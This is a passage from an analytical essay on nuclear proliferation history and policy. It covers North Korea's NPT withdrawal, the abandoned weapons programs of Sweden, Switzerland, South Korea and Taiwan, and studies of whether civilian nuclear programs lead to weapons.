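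North Korea did not urgently need nuclear power for electricity at that stage, since dams supplied 96 percent of the country's power by 1964. Woo argues that early work concentrated on radiation and radioactive materials for industry. By 1967 North Korea was asking its allies for a nuclear power station, according to Szalontai and Radchenko's *North Korea's Efforts to Acquire Nuclear Technology and Nuclear Weapons*. The Soviet Union and its allies refused or evaded these requests. They were already suspicious of Kim's ambitions, and his resistance to the Non-Proliferation Treaty made them more suspicious. One Soviet argument for the treaty was that it would restrain Japan. In 1969 the North Korean foreign minister told the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, that Japan could have an atomic bomb "at any time".

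Some historians think North Korea wanted nuclear weapons throughout. Kathryn Weathersby of the Wilson Center told the American broadcaster VOA that there was ample evidence of decades of attempts to get the bomb. But the documents she described from the 1970s and early 1980s concern requests for nuclear technology, which could serve civilian or military purposes. A Hungarian memorandum of February 1976 is more direct evidence. According to Fox News' *Documents North Korea Sought Nuke Program in 60s*, it records two North Korean embassy officials, a third secretary and a deputy military attaché, saying that the next Korean war would be nuclear. At their rank, they may not have known their government's plans.

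The reactors North Korea designed for itself are stronger evidence. The Wisconsin Project's *Pursuing the Bomb in North Korea* argued that these reactors, of 5, 50 and 200 megawatts, were too small to generate electricity economically and had no visible transmission lines. It quoted CIA director Robert Gates as telling Congress that their "sole purpose is to make plutonium". The largest, at Taechon, followed a 1950s French design intended mainly to produce plutonium, according to NTI's *Taecheon 200MWe Nuclear Reactor*. It could have made about 220 kilograms of plutonium a year, or more than 27 significant quantities, but North Korea never finished it.

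North Korea's official explanation for its graphite reactors was that it had no better option. KCNA wrote that Canada, Sweden and France had declined to sell it light-water reactors because of American export controls. The Soviet Union agreed in 1985 to supply three of 635 megawatts each, but the project got no further than a land survey. North Korea then chose a simpler type that used its own uranium and graphite. The Soviet deal was real, and the choice is plausible as engineering. But the deal's failure does not explain the first reactor, because construction began in 1979, six years before the Soviet agreement.

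The program was probably civilian in its first decades and had a weapons purpose by the time North Korea built the 1979 reactor and the reprocessing plant. The undeclared plutonium is hard to explain otherwise. The interest in electricity may still have been real, since a poor country could want both power stations and a bomb, and Pyongyang accepted a deal that would have given up the plants best suited to weapons. Even after the first test, the two purposes were hard to separate. Foreign visitors who saw a new enrichment plant at Yongbyon in 2010 thought it looked designed mainly for civilian power, but warned that North Korea could readily convert it to military use, according to the Nautilus Institute's *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*.

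### Was the withdrawal valid?

Lawyers disagree about whether anyone else may judge a departing member's reasons. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, pointed out that Article X lets each member decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in danger, so it did not matter whether the American threats were real. Customary law may require the member to decide in good faith, but the treaty provides no way to check this. Bunn and Rhinelander reply that the required statement of reasons would be pointless unless the Security Council could examine it. They think the Council may delay or forbid a withdrawal that threatens peace.

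These positions are compatible. Kirgis also accepted that the Council could treat a valid withdrawal as a threat to peace and impose sanctions. The Council's power to do this comes from the UN Charter, and any permanent member can veto its use. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* recounts that China prevented the Council from acting in 2003, and that the Council acted only after the first nuclear test.

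States also disagreed about whether North Korea had given the three months' notice that Article X requires. North Korea had suspended its 1993 notice with one day left, and it claimed that its withdrawal could therefore take effect on 11 January 2003. Most other governments held that it had remained an ordinary member since 1993, while North Korea said it had a "unique status" in which it accepted only limited inspection. Article X does not mention suspending a notice. If the suspension canceled the notice, North Korea had to give a new one, and its withdrawal could not properly take effect before April 2003. Kirgis doubted that even this would make the withdrawal invalid, because Article X words the notice as a promise, not a condition. A state that could prove harm from the short notice might in theory claim compensation.

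Article X of the treaty does not bar a violator from withdrawing. The International Atomic Energy Agency had found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement ten years before the country announced its withdrawal. Leaving would not erase that breach, but it would end the duty to admit inspectors.

The treaty's members have never settled whether North Korea is still one of them. At conferences, the chair kept North Korea's name plate behind the desk to avoid implying either that it was still a member or that its withdrawal had been accepted. In May 2026, North Korea's UN ambassador said the treaty did not bind the country under any circumstances, according to Particle.news' *North Korea Tells UN It Is Not Bound by Nuclear Non‑Proliferation Treaty*.

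### What a state may keep when it leaves

Since 2003, governments and experts have proposed ways to make leaving the treaty less useful. Most would preserve members' right to leave but try to stop them from using what they built or bought as members. Ford describes the main versions, as do Bunn and Rhinelander. The most detailed is by Pierre Goldschmidt, who ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left.

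| Proposal | What it would do | Would it have covered the Yongbyon plants? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2004 | Bar withdrawal by a state that has broken the treaty, or is accused of it | Yes |
| France, 2004 | Forbid a departing state to use nuclear material, plants or technology it acquired as a member | Only if "acquired" includes what it built itself |
| United States and South Korea, 2008 | End nuclear trade with the state, have it return or destroy what it obtained, and keep safeguards going | Yes for safeguards, hardly for returns |
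| Luxembourg | Keep all existing plants and material peaceful and under safeguards | Yes |
| Goldschmidt, 2020 | Have the Security Council decide in advance that enrichment and reprocessing plants stay under permanent safeguards | Yes |

The third column shows a weakness in any rule based on taking back foreign supplies. North Korea itself built the reactor and reprocessing plant that mattered most, and it got its centrifuge technology from a smuggling network. Permanent safeguards would have covered the plants, but North Korea had expelled the inspectors two weeks before it left the treaty. The proposals would have given other governments a clearer legal basis for responding, but those governments would still have needed to agree on a response.

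Almost none of this has become binding. In 2009 Security Council Resolution 1887 encouraged suppliers to ask for their goods back and urged them to make permanent safeguards a condition of sale. Ford attributes the lack of binding rules to Iran's interest in keeping its own option to withdraw, and to Russian and Chinese tolerance of proliferation that mainly troubles the United States. He also describes a more principled objection from many non-aligned countries, which think the treaty already favors the states with nuclear weapons and see any restriction on leaving as another burden on the rest.

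Ford himself would not ban withdrawal completely. If American protection collapsed and a country such as Poland or South Korea faced conquest by a nuclear-armed neighbor, he thinks it would be wrong to forbid that country to leave the treaty. He considers such cases extremely rare and would deter nearly every other withdrawal. But North Korea also claimed to face a nuclear threat to its survival. The Security Council would have to tell the two cases apart, and if the neighbor accused of making the threat were Russia or China, that neighbor would be a member of the Council.

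Iran, where deputies had drafted withdrawal bills by November 2026, may be the next test.

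## Four states that stopped short of weapons

North Korea left the treaty and built a bomb, but most governments that began working toward one gave up. According to Levite and Dalton, some thirty states explored getting nuclear weapons, or the ability to make them quickly, between the 1950s and the 1980s. Sweden, Switzerland, South Korea and Taiwan did so under cover of a civilian nuclear program or alongside one. None of the four ever had a working plant that could separate plutonium in quantity.

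| | Civilian vehicle | Furthest stage | What stopped it | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sweden** | Heavy-water reactors for Swedish uranium | Weapon designs and most of a production chain | Public opinion, cheaper American fuel, American pressure | Trained people and an ordinary power industry |
| **Switzerland** | Heavy-water test reactor at Lucens | Studies on paper | Cost, an accident, the Non-Proliferation Treaty | A small study group, until 1988 |
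| **South Korea** | Power program, with a French reprocessing plant on order | Design and missile teams, no plutonium | American threats and reassurance | A large nuclear industry that needs American consent to enrich or reprocess |
| **Taiwan** | Canadian research reactor | A secret reprocessing plant under construction | American intervention, helped by an informant | Trained people, without the reactor |

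### Sweden's reactors and "protection research"

A couple of weeks after Hiroshima, the Swedish military asked the new National Defense Research Agency (FOA) how Sweden might use the technology. FOA's first report, in 1948, was optimistic because Sweden had good scientists and a lot of uranium, though it was low-grade. In 1949 FOA agreed with AB Atomenergi, the state company in charge of civilian nuclear power, that FOA would do the weapons research and the company would build the reactors and a reprocessing plant. *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb* (Jonter 2019) explains that this arrangement was meant to let Sweden move easily to a bomb if parliament wanted one. Hedging was therefore part of Sweden's plans from the start.

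The planners chose reactors that used heavy water and natural uranium because they did not expect the United States to sell uranium for a weapons program. The Ågesta reactor, south of Stockholm, was ready in 1964 and cost about 175 million kronor, five times the original estimate, according to Vattenfall's *Ågesta nuclear combined heat and power plant*. A second, larger reactor, at Marviken, never operated. According to *Model or Muddle?*, a study of Swedish radioactive waste policy, Sweden planned in the early 1960s to build a large underground reprocessing plant at Sannäs, on the west coast, for the fuel from both reactors. The 1946 list of dangerous activities included national uranium production, plutonium-producing reactors and reprocessing.

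In 1955 FOA concluded that Sweden could make a weapon once it had plutonium, and its scientists planned for 100 tactical weapons. *Sweden and the Bomb* (Jonter 2001), an earlier study for the Swedish nuclear inspectorate, therefore dated the country's "latent capability" to 1955, two years before Stephen Meyer's date. But in 1968 Sweden still had no reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium, so the 1955 date marks only when Swedish scientists thought they could do the rest of the work.

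By 1958 the question of whether to build a bomb had split the governing Social Democrats, and Prime Minister Tage Erlander needed a compromise. His government proposed two research programs, one to prepare a weapon and the other to study how to protect Sweden against a nuclear attack. Parliament approved only the second and postponed the decision on the bomb. The government admitted at the time that nobody could draw a clear line between research on protection and research on construction, and in 1960 parliament widened the definition of protection.

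Jonter found from declassified files that FOA exceeded its limits at least twice, by working out the technical and economic requirements for producing weapons. He thinks the government adopted the term "protection research" largely to escape criticism. Anders Fröman, a former FOA scientist who helped to declassify the files, disagreed with him on that point. Either way, the limit depended on the purpose of the research, as India's promise about CIRUS had depended on the purpose of the reactor. Studying how bombs work can serve a defensive purpose, because it helps a country learn what a bomb would do to its cities.

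The delay gave opponents time to organize. Inga Thorsson, who led the party's women's federation, campaigned against the bomb, and Swedish newspapers printed nearly 3,000 articles on the subject between 1954 and 1959. In 1957, 40 percent of Swedes wanted nuclear weapons and 36 percent did not. By 1965, only 17 percent were in favor and 69 percent against. The armed forces also lost interest. The army and navy feared that the air force would get most of the money, and the air force feared for its new fighter aircraft.

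American policy also discouraged Sweden from building weapons. At the end of the 1950s Washington cut the price of enriched uranium, which made light-water reactors cheaper to run than the Swedish type, and buyers had to promise not to use the fuel for weapons. Sweden also wanted American missiles. A 1960 US National Security Council paper said the United States should be prepared to help Sweden against a Soviet attack. Jonter found no evidence that anyone told the Swedish government, but Swedish commanders seem to have come to believe that American nuclear weapons protected them.

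When Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 19 August 1968, it still lacked a reprocessing plant, a secure supply of heavy water and a finished way to deliver a bomb. Its engineers kept their skills, and Sweden is among the countries that later built centrifuges with modest staff and equipment. The nuclear inspectorate submitted Jonter's history to the IAEA with Sweden's declaration under the Additional Protocol to show that the weapons work had ended, though the protocol did not require the history.

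### Switzerland's paper program

In July 1958 the Swiss government declared that the army needed the most effective weapons available, including nuclear ones, to protect the country's neutrality. In 1962 Swiss voters rejected a proposal to ban nuclear weapons, according to the Swiss National Museum's *Plans for a Swiss atomic bomb* (2019).

The civilian project was an experimental power station in a rock cavern at Lucens, in western Switzerland. ENSI's *Lucens*, a page by the Swiss nuclear regulator, describes its purpose as preparing the way for nuclear energy "made in Switzerland". According to save.ch's *The near disaster*, an account by a group that campaigns against nuclear power, the historian Michael Fischer thinks that military interest probably helped to start the project, because a heavy-water reactor would have produced weapons-grade plutonium as a by-product.

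On 21 January 1969, as the plant was going into service, a fuel rod melted and exploded. Weibel (2026) writes in *Switzerland's brush with nuclear disaster* that the country came extremely close to catastrophe. The accident ended Swiss hopes of building power reactors without foreign help. According to SwissCommunity's *Swiss reactor meltdown*, recent historical research suggests it was also a major reason Switzerland shelved its plans for a bomb.

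It is hard to say how large a role the Lucens accident played. The Mirage affair, a scandal over the soaring cost of French fighter jets, had already set back the weapons plans in 1964. Switzerland also had almost no uranium of its own. It signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in November 1969, ten months after the accident, but would have faced the same treaty without the accident. The Swiss National Museum attributes the signing to pressure from the superpowers.

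Switzerland did not ratify the treaty until 1977, and a military working group on nuclear questions, created in 1969, met until 1988. The group mostly studied what Switzerland could do if the treaty collapsed. The historian Mauro Cerutti notes that researchers could not yet see all the general staff's files on the group, so its work may have gone somewhat further than the published record indicates. The Swiss National Museum nevertheless calls the Swiss bomb a "paper tiger" that never got past the stage of "theoretical possibility". Dating the program's end to 1988 makes it look much longer than it was, because the group that closed that year was little more than a committee.

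### South Korea and the French plant

President Park Chung Hee of South Korea had a more urgent motive. In January 1968 North Korean commandos tried to storm his residence, and two years later the Nixon administration decided to withdraw about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in the country. Park concluded that the United States might abandon him. He told *The Washington Post* in June 1975 that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if it lost American nuclear protection (Choi and Lee, 2024, *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*).

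By then Park had already started a weapons program, code-named Project 890. *Park Chung Hee, the US-ROK Strategic Relationship, and the Bomb* (Hayes, Moon and Bruce, 2011) describes the program, drawing on a CIA study of June 1978. Park authorized work on a weapon design in December 1974. About fifty people worked on the warhead, but they quarreled, were often out of their depth and made little progress. The missile team had more than 250. The CIA found that nobody had ever written a study of whether South Korea should build, deploy or use nuclear weapons.

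The plutonium was to come through the civilian program. South Korea was buying power reactors from American and Canadian firms and negotiating for a small reprocessing plant from France. When the American ambassador demanded in September 1975 that Seoul cancel the plant, the acting foreign minister answered that it was strictly for "study and research purposes" and that Japan was doing the same. According to Burr (2017), in *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I*, the South Korean ambassador argued in Washington the next month that the plant was too small to matter. Robert Ingersoll, the deputy secretary of state, replied that in a year of uninterrupted operation it could produce 20 kilograms of plutonium, or two and a half significant quantities. The ambassador called this "devastating" and conceded that Seoul might have to cancel.

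American officials also had leverage. In *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a memorandum to Henry Kissinger, Lodal and Elliott proposed warning Seoul that the plant could endanger American nuclear assistance, in particular a government loan for South Korea's second American-built power reactor. Canada insisted on a say over any reprocessing of fuel from the reactor it was selling. Jang argues in *Bringing Seoul into the Non-Proliferation Regime* that the Canadian sale did more than American pressure to get South Korea to ratify the Non-Proliferation Treaty in April 1975. The French were less of an obstacle than Washington had feared. A French official said there was not much money in reprocessing plants and that France would not object to a cancellation if somebody reimbursed the manufacturer, Saint-Gobain.

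Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December. Hayes and colleagues think American reassurance persuaded him more than American threats did. In August 1976 North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in the demilitarized zone in a dispute over pruning a tree. The United States sent warships and flew B-52 bombers toward the border every day, which was more than Park had expected. His weapons team's poor record also made the project easier to give up. Choi and Lee emphasize bargaining. They argue that Seoul was ready to trade away the French contract and held out to see what Washington would offer. If they are right, Park got part of what he wanted from the program without producing any plutonium.

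The stop was also incomplete. Missile work resumed in September 1977, after President Carter decided to withdraw American troops and nuclear weapons. In 1978 the CIA found no sign of weapon design, enrichment, reprocessing or a stockpile, but it reported that South Korean researchers still thought they should keep the option open. President Chun Doo-hwan's government closed the institutes for nuclear weapons and missile research in 1982, according to Han (2020), in *South Korea and Nuclear Weapons*.

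In 2004 South Korea admitted to the IAEA that its scientists had separated plutonium in the early 1980s and enriched uranium in 2000 without declaring either activity. The laboratory samples they produced were far too small for a weapon. The agency's secretariat reported the failure to its governors, who decided against a formal finding of non-compliance, according to the online encyclopedia article *South Korea and weapons of mass destruction*. The governors had made such a finding against North Korea in 1993, but that government was refusing access. The South Korean experiments still weaken the case for relying on inspection, because inspectors did not detect either of them at the time.

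### Seoul's debate in 2026

Levite and Dalton report that many South Korean politicians and some former officials now urge their country to acquire "nuclear latency", by which they openly mean the ability to make nuclear weapons. Latency in this sense is a political goal, which brings it close to hedging.

South Korean sources that Burr cited in 2017 thought the country could make a testable device in six to nine months. That estimate is probably optimistic. South Korea has a large reactor industry and advanced missiles, but unlike Japan it has no reprocessing plant and no stock of separated plutonium, so it would first have to build a way to make the material. Under its nuclear agreement with the United States, it also needs Washington's consent to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel.

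Seoul wants to change that agreement. In a joint document of November 2025 the two governments addressed South Korean enrichment and reprocessing, and the United States approved a plan for South Korean nuclear-powered submarines. Their delegations met in June 2026. A second round was due in July but had no date as of 1 October, according to The Korea Times' *Korea expects faster progress in security talks with US following investment announcement* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea* reported that on 29 October an American official in Seoul saw "opportunities for collaboration" on enrichment and reprocessing but said the two sides still had many issues to work through. News reports the next day quoted a senior South Korean presidential official as saying the talks were on hold.

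The United States can still refuse consent, but it now has more to lose by refusing than it did in 1975, when South Korea needed an American loan to build a reactor. As of 2026, South Korea has promised to invest $350 billion in the United States in return for lower tariffs, and President Trump has named eight large reactors among the projects. The American official in Seoul said that his country needed experienced Korean companies. A South Korean vice foreign minister told lawmakers that the investments were "closely linked to security matters".

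The submarines are a separate request but concern the same material. In September South Korea told the IAEA that it wanted to begin consultations on the arrangement a state needs before it takes submarine fuel out of ordinary safeguards. An opinion piece, The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026), lists what the allies still have to settle, including who supplies the fuel and how far it is enriched. South Korea would gain submarines without an enrichment plant if the United States supplied finished fuel, but would have both if it made the fuel itself.

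Supporters of the South Korean position can point out that Japan received American consent to reprocess decades ago. Chew (2026), in *Nuclear Latency is Not Nuclear Proliferation*, names Japan, Germany, the Netherlands, Brazil and Argentina as countries that enrich uranium without intending to build weapons, and argues that denying newcomers the same right would be unjustifiable. He would judge countries by their intentions more than by their technology. But South Korea would have more trouble meeting that standard than the countries he lists, because some of its politicians say the purpose is to build weapons. A South Korean government that wanted only reliable fuel would have to show why it needed its own plant instead of a long-term contract.

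### Taiwan's reactor and its informant

Taiwan's program began in the 1960s as an attempt to keep up with China, which first tested a bomb in 1964. In 1967 the Defense Ministry drew up a plan to acquire the means to produce plutonium. Wu Ta-you, a physicist who advised President Chiang Kai-shek on science, opposed the plan and helped stop it, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Bomb Program Revealed*.

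Taiwan nevertheless bought a research reactor of the same family as CIRUS from Canada in the late 1960s. It counted as dangerous under the 1946 criteria for the same reasons, but unlike CIRUS, it was inspected by the IAEA. A history written with the help of one of the program's engineers calls the reactor the central feature of the weapons effort, according to the bookseller Barnes & Noble.

Inspections and American pressure worked together in Taiwan. In September 1976 Taiwan pledged not to build reprocessing facilities. The Diplomat's *Declassified US Attempts to Rein in Chiang Ching-kuo's Nuclear Ambitions* (2016) reports that in 1977 IAEA inspectors detected attempts to use fuel from the reactor outside the facility, in violation of safeguards. According to the National Security Archive's *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, the United States secretly confronted the government in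 1976, 1977 and 1978. It also sought permission to take the used fuel to America.

Taiwan broke the promise in the 1980s, when it began work on another secret plant for separating plutonium. It seems to have wanted the materials, skills and equipment to build a device within a few months, before Beijing or Washington could react, but not to have decided to build one. This is very close to the threshold that Levite and Dalton define.

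Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, a senior engineer in the program, was reporting on it to the CIA. Cheung recounts in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that Chang left for the United States in January 1988. By March, Taiwan had stopped building the plant and shut down the reactor under American pressure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1988), which summarized a report in *The New York Times*. Taiwan denied that it had planned to make weapons. Chang said 29 years later that he had feared ambitious politicians might use them, according to Focus Taiwan.

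Taiwan had wanted a bomb because of the threat from China. It kept its trained engineers but lost its best source of plutonium, and it later accepted the agency's stronger inspections. According to an older profile by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a new program was unlikely because the United States would object and China might respond with force.

### Which of these did the stopping?

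Alliance pressure mattered most in South Korea and Taiwan. Both relied on the United States for defense and for their nuclear industries, so American officials could threaten to withdraw support that mattered more to them than the bomb. The pressure worked best when it came with protection, and it had to be repeated because both governments resumed some of the work after first backing down. By contrast, the United States eased its pressure on Pakistan once it needed Pakistani help in Afghanistan.

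Cost and domestic politics mattered more in neutral Sweden and Switzerland. Swedish voters turned against the bomb, but Swiss voters refused to ban it. In both countries, weapons plans competed with expensive aircraft for funding, and home-built reactors looked uneconomical once American fuel was cheap. South Korea and Taiwan were under authoritarian rule and had no public campaign like Sweden's, and individuals such as Wu and Chang had unusual influence there.

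Choi and Lee summarize a broader economic explanation by the political scientist Etel Solingen. She argues that South Korea, Taiwan and Japan held back because they depended on an American-led world market and risked losing access to it, while a more isolated country such as North Korea had less to lose. This explanation fits the two Asian cases well, but economic dependence is hard to separate from military dependence when the same ally provides both the market and the troops.

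None of the four states stopped because of inspections alone. Inspections gave the United States evidence against Taiwan in 1977, but the decisive information in 1988 came from a spy. Inspections had little effect in Sweden or Switzerland, which made their main decisions before the treaty's inspections began.

All four countries lacked the same step, reprocessing, which the 1946 board had reserved for the international authority, though no government stopped because it had reached a line between safe and dangerous work. Reprocessing is hard to explain as ordinary research once someone calculates how much plutonium it would produce, and a country that orders a plant abroad gives its suppliers a chance to refuse. The 1946 line was a useful guide to where outsiders should apply pressure, even though no authority existed to enforce it.

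The four cases cannot show how often such pressure succeeds, because all of them are successes. India tested a device with plutonium from a similar Canadian reactor, but it also had an uninspected reprocessing plant and no American security guarantee to lose, so the comparison does not establish which difference mattered more. In each country, several causes occurred at almost the same time, as the accident and the treaty did in Switzerland in 1969.

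The surviving records also skew this history toward the American view. Sweden opened most of its files, but the papers that would explain Park's decisions may not exist, and much of what historians know about South Korea and Taiwan comes from American documents. Diplomats trying to stop a program tend to record their own efforts more fully than the doubts of the other side's engineers and treasury officials. American pressure was probably decisive in both places, but South Korean or Taiwanese records might show that cost and incompetence mattered more than the American documents suggest.

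## Whether civilian programs lead to weapons

Sweden chose its first power reactors partly because they could supply material for a bomb, but it built power stations and never a bomb. India and Pakistan built both power stations and bombs. Individual cases cannot settle whether civilian nuclear programs generally lead to weapons, so political scientists have compared most of the world's countries year by year since 1945. Their results conflict, largely because they count different things as civilian nuclear assistance.

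The argument that civilian programs lead to weapons has three premises:

1. A civilian program gives a government nuclear material, trained people and a respectable reason for owning nuclear plants.
2. These advantages make a bomb cheaper and easier to build.
3. Governments that can build a bomb more cheaply do so more often.

Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes the view that civilian programs lead to weapons and argues against it. He quotes Victor Gilinsky, an American nuclear regulator who in the 1970s called energy programs "the quickest, cheapest, and least risky route to nuclear weapons". John Holdren argued in 1983 that an energy program could tempt a government to build a bomb after a provocation too small to make it start a weapons program from scratch. Some scholars also argue that a nuclear establishment might lobby for weapons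 to increase its own budget and prestige.

### Material, skills and cover

The premise is well supported for skills and partly supported for material, since many countries with power reactors also built the plants that make weapons material. Miller counts 21 countries that developed enrichment or reprocessing without acquiring weapons, and 15 of them had nuclear energy programs.

The claim about cover is much weaker, because governments have known since 1946 that civilian plants can hide a weapons program. They watch such plants closely, and this is easy because an energy program has large buildings, known scientists, foreign suppliers and usually inspectors.

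Miller tested this with 60 declassified American intelligence assessments of weapons programs in 15 countries, which Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had already judged for accuracy. The agencies underestimated the weapons program in 51.5 percent of assessments when the country had no power reactor running or under construction, and in 14.8 percent when it had one.

Analysts were hardly more accurate about countries with nuclear power programs, since they overestimated those countries' weapons programs 48.1 percent of the time, against 15.2 percent for countries without nuclear power. A power program therefore seems to have made analysts more suspicious without making them much better informed. That suspicion still makes a power plant poor cover for a weapons program. The American government chose which assessments to declassify and may have held back some of its worst errors.

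Iraq shows how the expectation that weapons would come from civilian programs could mislead. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons program in Iraq and thought an Iraqi bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. But Iraq acquired enrichment technology, largely in secret, and Miller judges that it was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when it lost the Gulf War in 1991. South Africa is a counterexample, because it used its energy program to justify the enrichment plant that later made uranium for its bombs. American agencies still mostly underestimated its weapons program.

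### Easier to build, costlier to be caught

The best evidence for the second premise concerns direct help with weapons material. *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009) lists four obstacles a supplier can remove. The supplier can provide proven designs, send technicians who already know how to run the plant, cut the cost, and speed up the work so much that other governments find out too late. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and one small research reactor. France then built it a large reactor and a reprocessing plant, gave it a weapon design, and let Israeli observers attend French tests. Israel assembled its first weapon in 1967.

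Miller's main reply is that ordinary power programs also make a country more vulnerable to outside pressure. In 2017 only 12 countries made fuel rods for light-water reactors, while 31 had working nuclear energy programs. A government caught building a bomb may lose fuel, spare parts and credit for power stations it has already paid for. At a meeting in 1977, most Taiwanese officials said Taiwan had to accept American demands because nuclear plants would soon supply half its electricity and Washington controlled the fuel.

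The same dependence can lead the nuclear establishment to oppose weapons. After North Korea's 2006 test, Japanese nuclear industry officials objected to even considering a bomb because it might harm their plans for reprocessing.

Among countries that were seeking weapons between 1945 and 2000, those with power reactors running or under construction faced American nonproliferation sanctions in 29 percent of the years, compared with 8.9 percent for those without. Miller concedes that unilateral American sanctions have seldom forced a government to stop seeking weapons, though they may slow it down. France, India, Pakistan and South Africa all acquired weapons while they had energy programs. The United States did not sanction France, and it waived its sanctions on India and Pakistan when it had other priorities. South African leaders expected to stay under sanctions because of apartheid, whatever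 they did about the bomb. The restraining effect of sanctions thus depends on suppliers' willingness to impose them.

### What the studies counted

The third premise is a claim about frequency, and here the statistical studies disagree.

| Study | What counts as help | Data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | Any agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation | More than 2,000 agreements between pairs of states, 1950–2000 | Recipients more likely to start a weapons program and to finish it |
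| Kroenig | Help with weapon design, weapons-grade material, enrichment or reprocessing | 156 countries, 1945–2000 | Risk of acquiring weapons about eight times as high |
| Miller | A power reactor running or under construction | Country-years, 1954–2000 | No clear effect |

Fuhrmann (2009) made the broadest claim in *Spreading Temptation*. He found that even training scientists or supplying a research reactor made weapons more likely, especially when the recipient faced a security threat. In his view, "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010) responded to him in the same journal with *Civilian Nuclear Cooperation and the Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. According to Miller's review of the literature, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow similarly found in 2014 that countries receiving the IAEA's technical aid with the nuclear fuel cycle were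 more likely to seek weapons.

Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how a country's characteristics change its risk of an event in a given year. Sensitive help raised the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons by 711 percent, after he controlled for income, industry, rivalries, alliances, type of government and trade. Industrial capacity multiplied the risk about thirty times. The result for sensitive help held when he removed China, Israel and Pakistan one at a time, but it rests on very few cases. Nine states had acquired weapons by 2000, and only those three had received sensitive help.

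Four of the twelve recipients on his list have built a weapon, most recently North Korea in 2006. Some of his classifications are also debatable. He describes Egypt in the text as a country that suppliers turned away, but his list includes it as a recipient of French help on reprocessing from 1980. He leaves India off the list, although it had American designs for a reprocessing plant. Counting India as a recipient would probably have made the association stronger.

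Kroenig's category resembles the dangerous list of 1946, except that it leaves out uranium mining and reactors that make plutonium. The strongest statistical link between foreign help and weapons therefore concerns work that the 1946 board wanted to keep out of national control. Fuhrmann claims that work on the safe list also spreads weapons, but Kroenig's study did not test this.

Miller looked only at power reactors and found 28 countries that had one running or under construction but never pursued weapons up to 2009. In an average year, countries with a reactor running or under construction had a 0.51 percent chance of starting a weapons program, compared with 0.20 percent for other countries. If there were no real difference, a gap that size would appear by chance about one time in ten. If only running reactors count, the order reverses, with 0.17 percent for countries that had one and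 0.25 percent for the rest.

These percentages come from very few cases. They imply that the first comparison is between four new weapons programs in 780 country-years and eleven in 5,418. The second compares one program with fourteen. One doubtful case can therefore change the answer, and Iran is doubtful because it had stopped work on its power reactor when its weapons program began. In one of Miller's models, dropping Iran turned a borderline result into one that chance could easily explain.

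He ran nine models. In seven, countries with energy programs had slightly lower odds of seeking weapons, but he could not distinguish the effect from zero in any of the nine. In the model that controlled for wealth and industry, countries with energy programs had 40 percent higher odds, while industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. He admits that with so few cases of countries seeking weapons, his tests could miss a moderate effect.

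Energy programs also made little difference to whether countries that sought weapons acquired them. Four of the nine with an energy program succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. If North Korea is counted in the first group, the rates become 50 and about 29 percent, a larger gap but one that could still be due to chance. Miller can defend leaving North Korea in the second group, since it kept its reactors secret for years.

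The article did not find an effect in either direction, which is different from finding that reactors prevent weapons. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, is right to object to a pro-nuclear writer who cites the article as proof that adopting nuclear power makes a country less likely to start a weapons program.

Fuhrmann and Miller disagree partly because of countries that signed nuclear power agreements but never started building a reactor. Miller found more than twenty of these in Fuhrmann's data, including Australia, Egypt, Iraq, Libya and Syria, all five of which are also on Miller's own list of countries that sought weapons. These five can count as evidence that agreements are dangerous in a study of agreements, depending on when they signed, but as weapons seekers without an energy program in a study of reactors. Miller's definition of an energy program also excludes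 research reactors, so his result has little bearing on India's route to weapons.

### Which came first?

The most serious problem for all these studies is reverse causation. Suppose a government privately wants a bomb, or at least the option of one. It signs cooperation agreements, sends students abroad and orders a reactor, and a few years later its cabinet approves a weapons program. In the data, civilian aid will appear to have led to the weapons work, although the government's original wish caused both.

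Miller lists ten countries that had a power reactor running or under construction while they sought weapons. Five of them (France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan) began building power reactors only after starting their weapons programs. Of the other five, only Argentina had a working power reactor first, and scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb. Pakistan's first power reactor began operating eleven months after its weapons program started.

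Miller partly addressed this problem by comparing each country's reactors with what it did the following year, so that a weapons program already under way would not count as a result of the reactors. But a one-year gap does not help if the government decided to seek weapons ten years earlier. His data date a weapons program from steps such as a cabinet-level decision, movement toward weaponization or the development of dedicated technology, so they would miss a minister's private hopes.

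Kroenig answers his question better by repeating the analysis with only the 18 countries that had weapons programs, all of which had shown some desire for a bomb. Sensitive help still raised the risk of acquiring one by 338 percent, to a little over four times the level without help. The drop from eight times to four is what one would expect if part of the first estimate reflected how much the recipients wanted weapons. He also paired recipients with similar countries that got no help, and the estimated increase rose to more than 1,200 percent. Pairing can account for measurable traits such as wealth and alliances, but not for how badly leaders wanted a bomb.

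Suppliers also choose whom to help. *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side* (Fuhrmann 2009) found that governments mainly offer civilian nuclear aid to allies, to the enemies of their enemies and, if they are democracies themselves, to other democracies. This could bias the results in either direction. An ally under American protection has less need of a bomb, which would make aid look harmless. A country that shares an enemy with its supplier may want both the aid and the bomb because of that threat. Fuhrmann's finding that aid is riskiest when given to threatened countries fits his theory of temptation, but reverse causation would produce roughly the same pattern.

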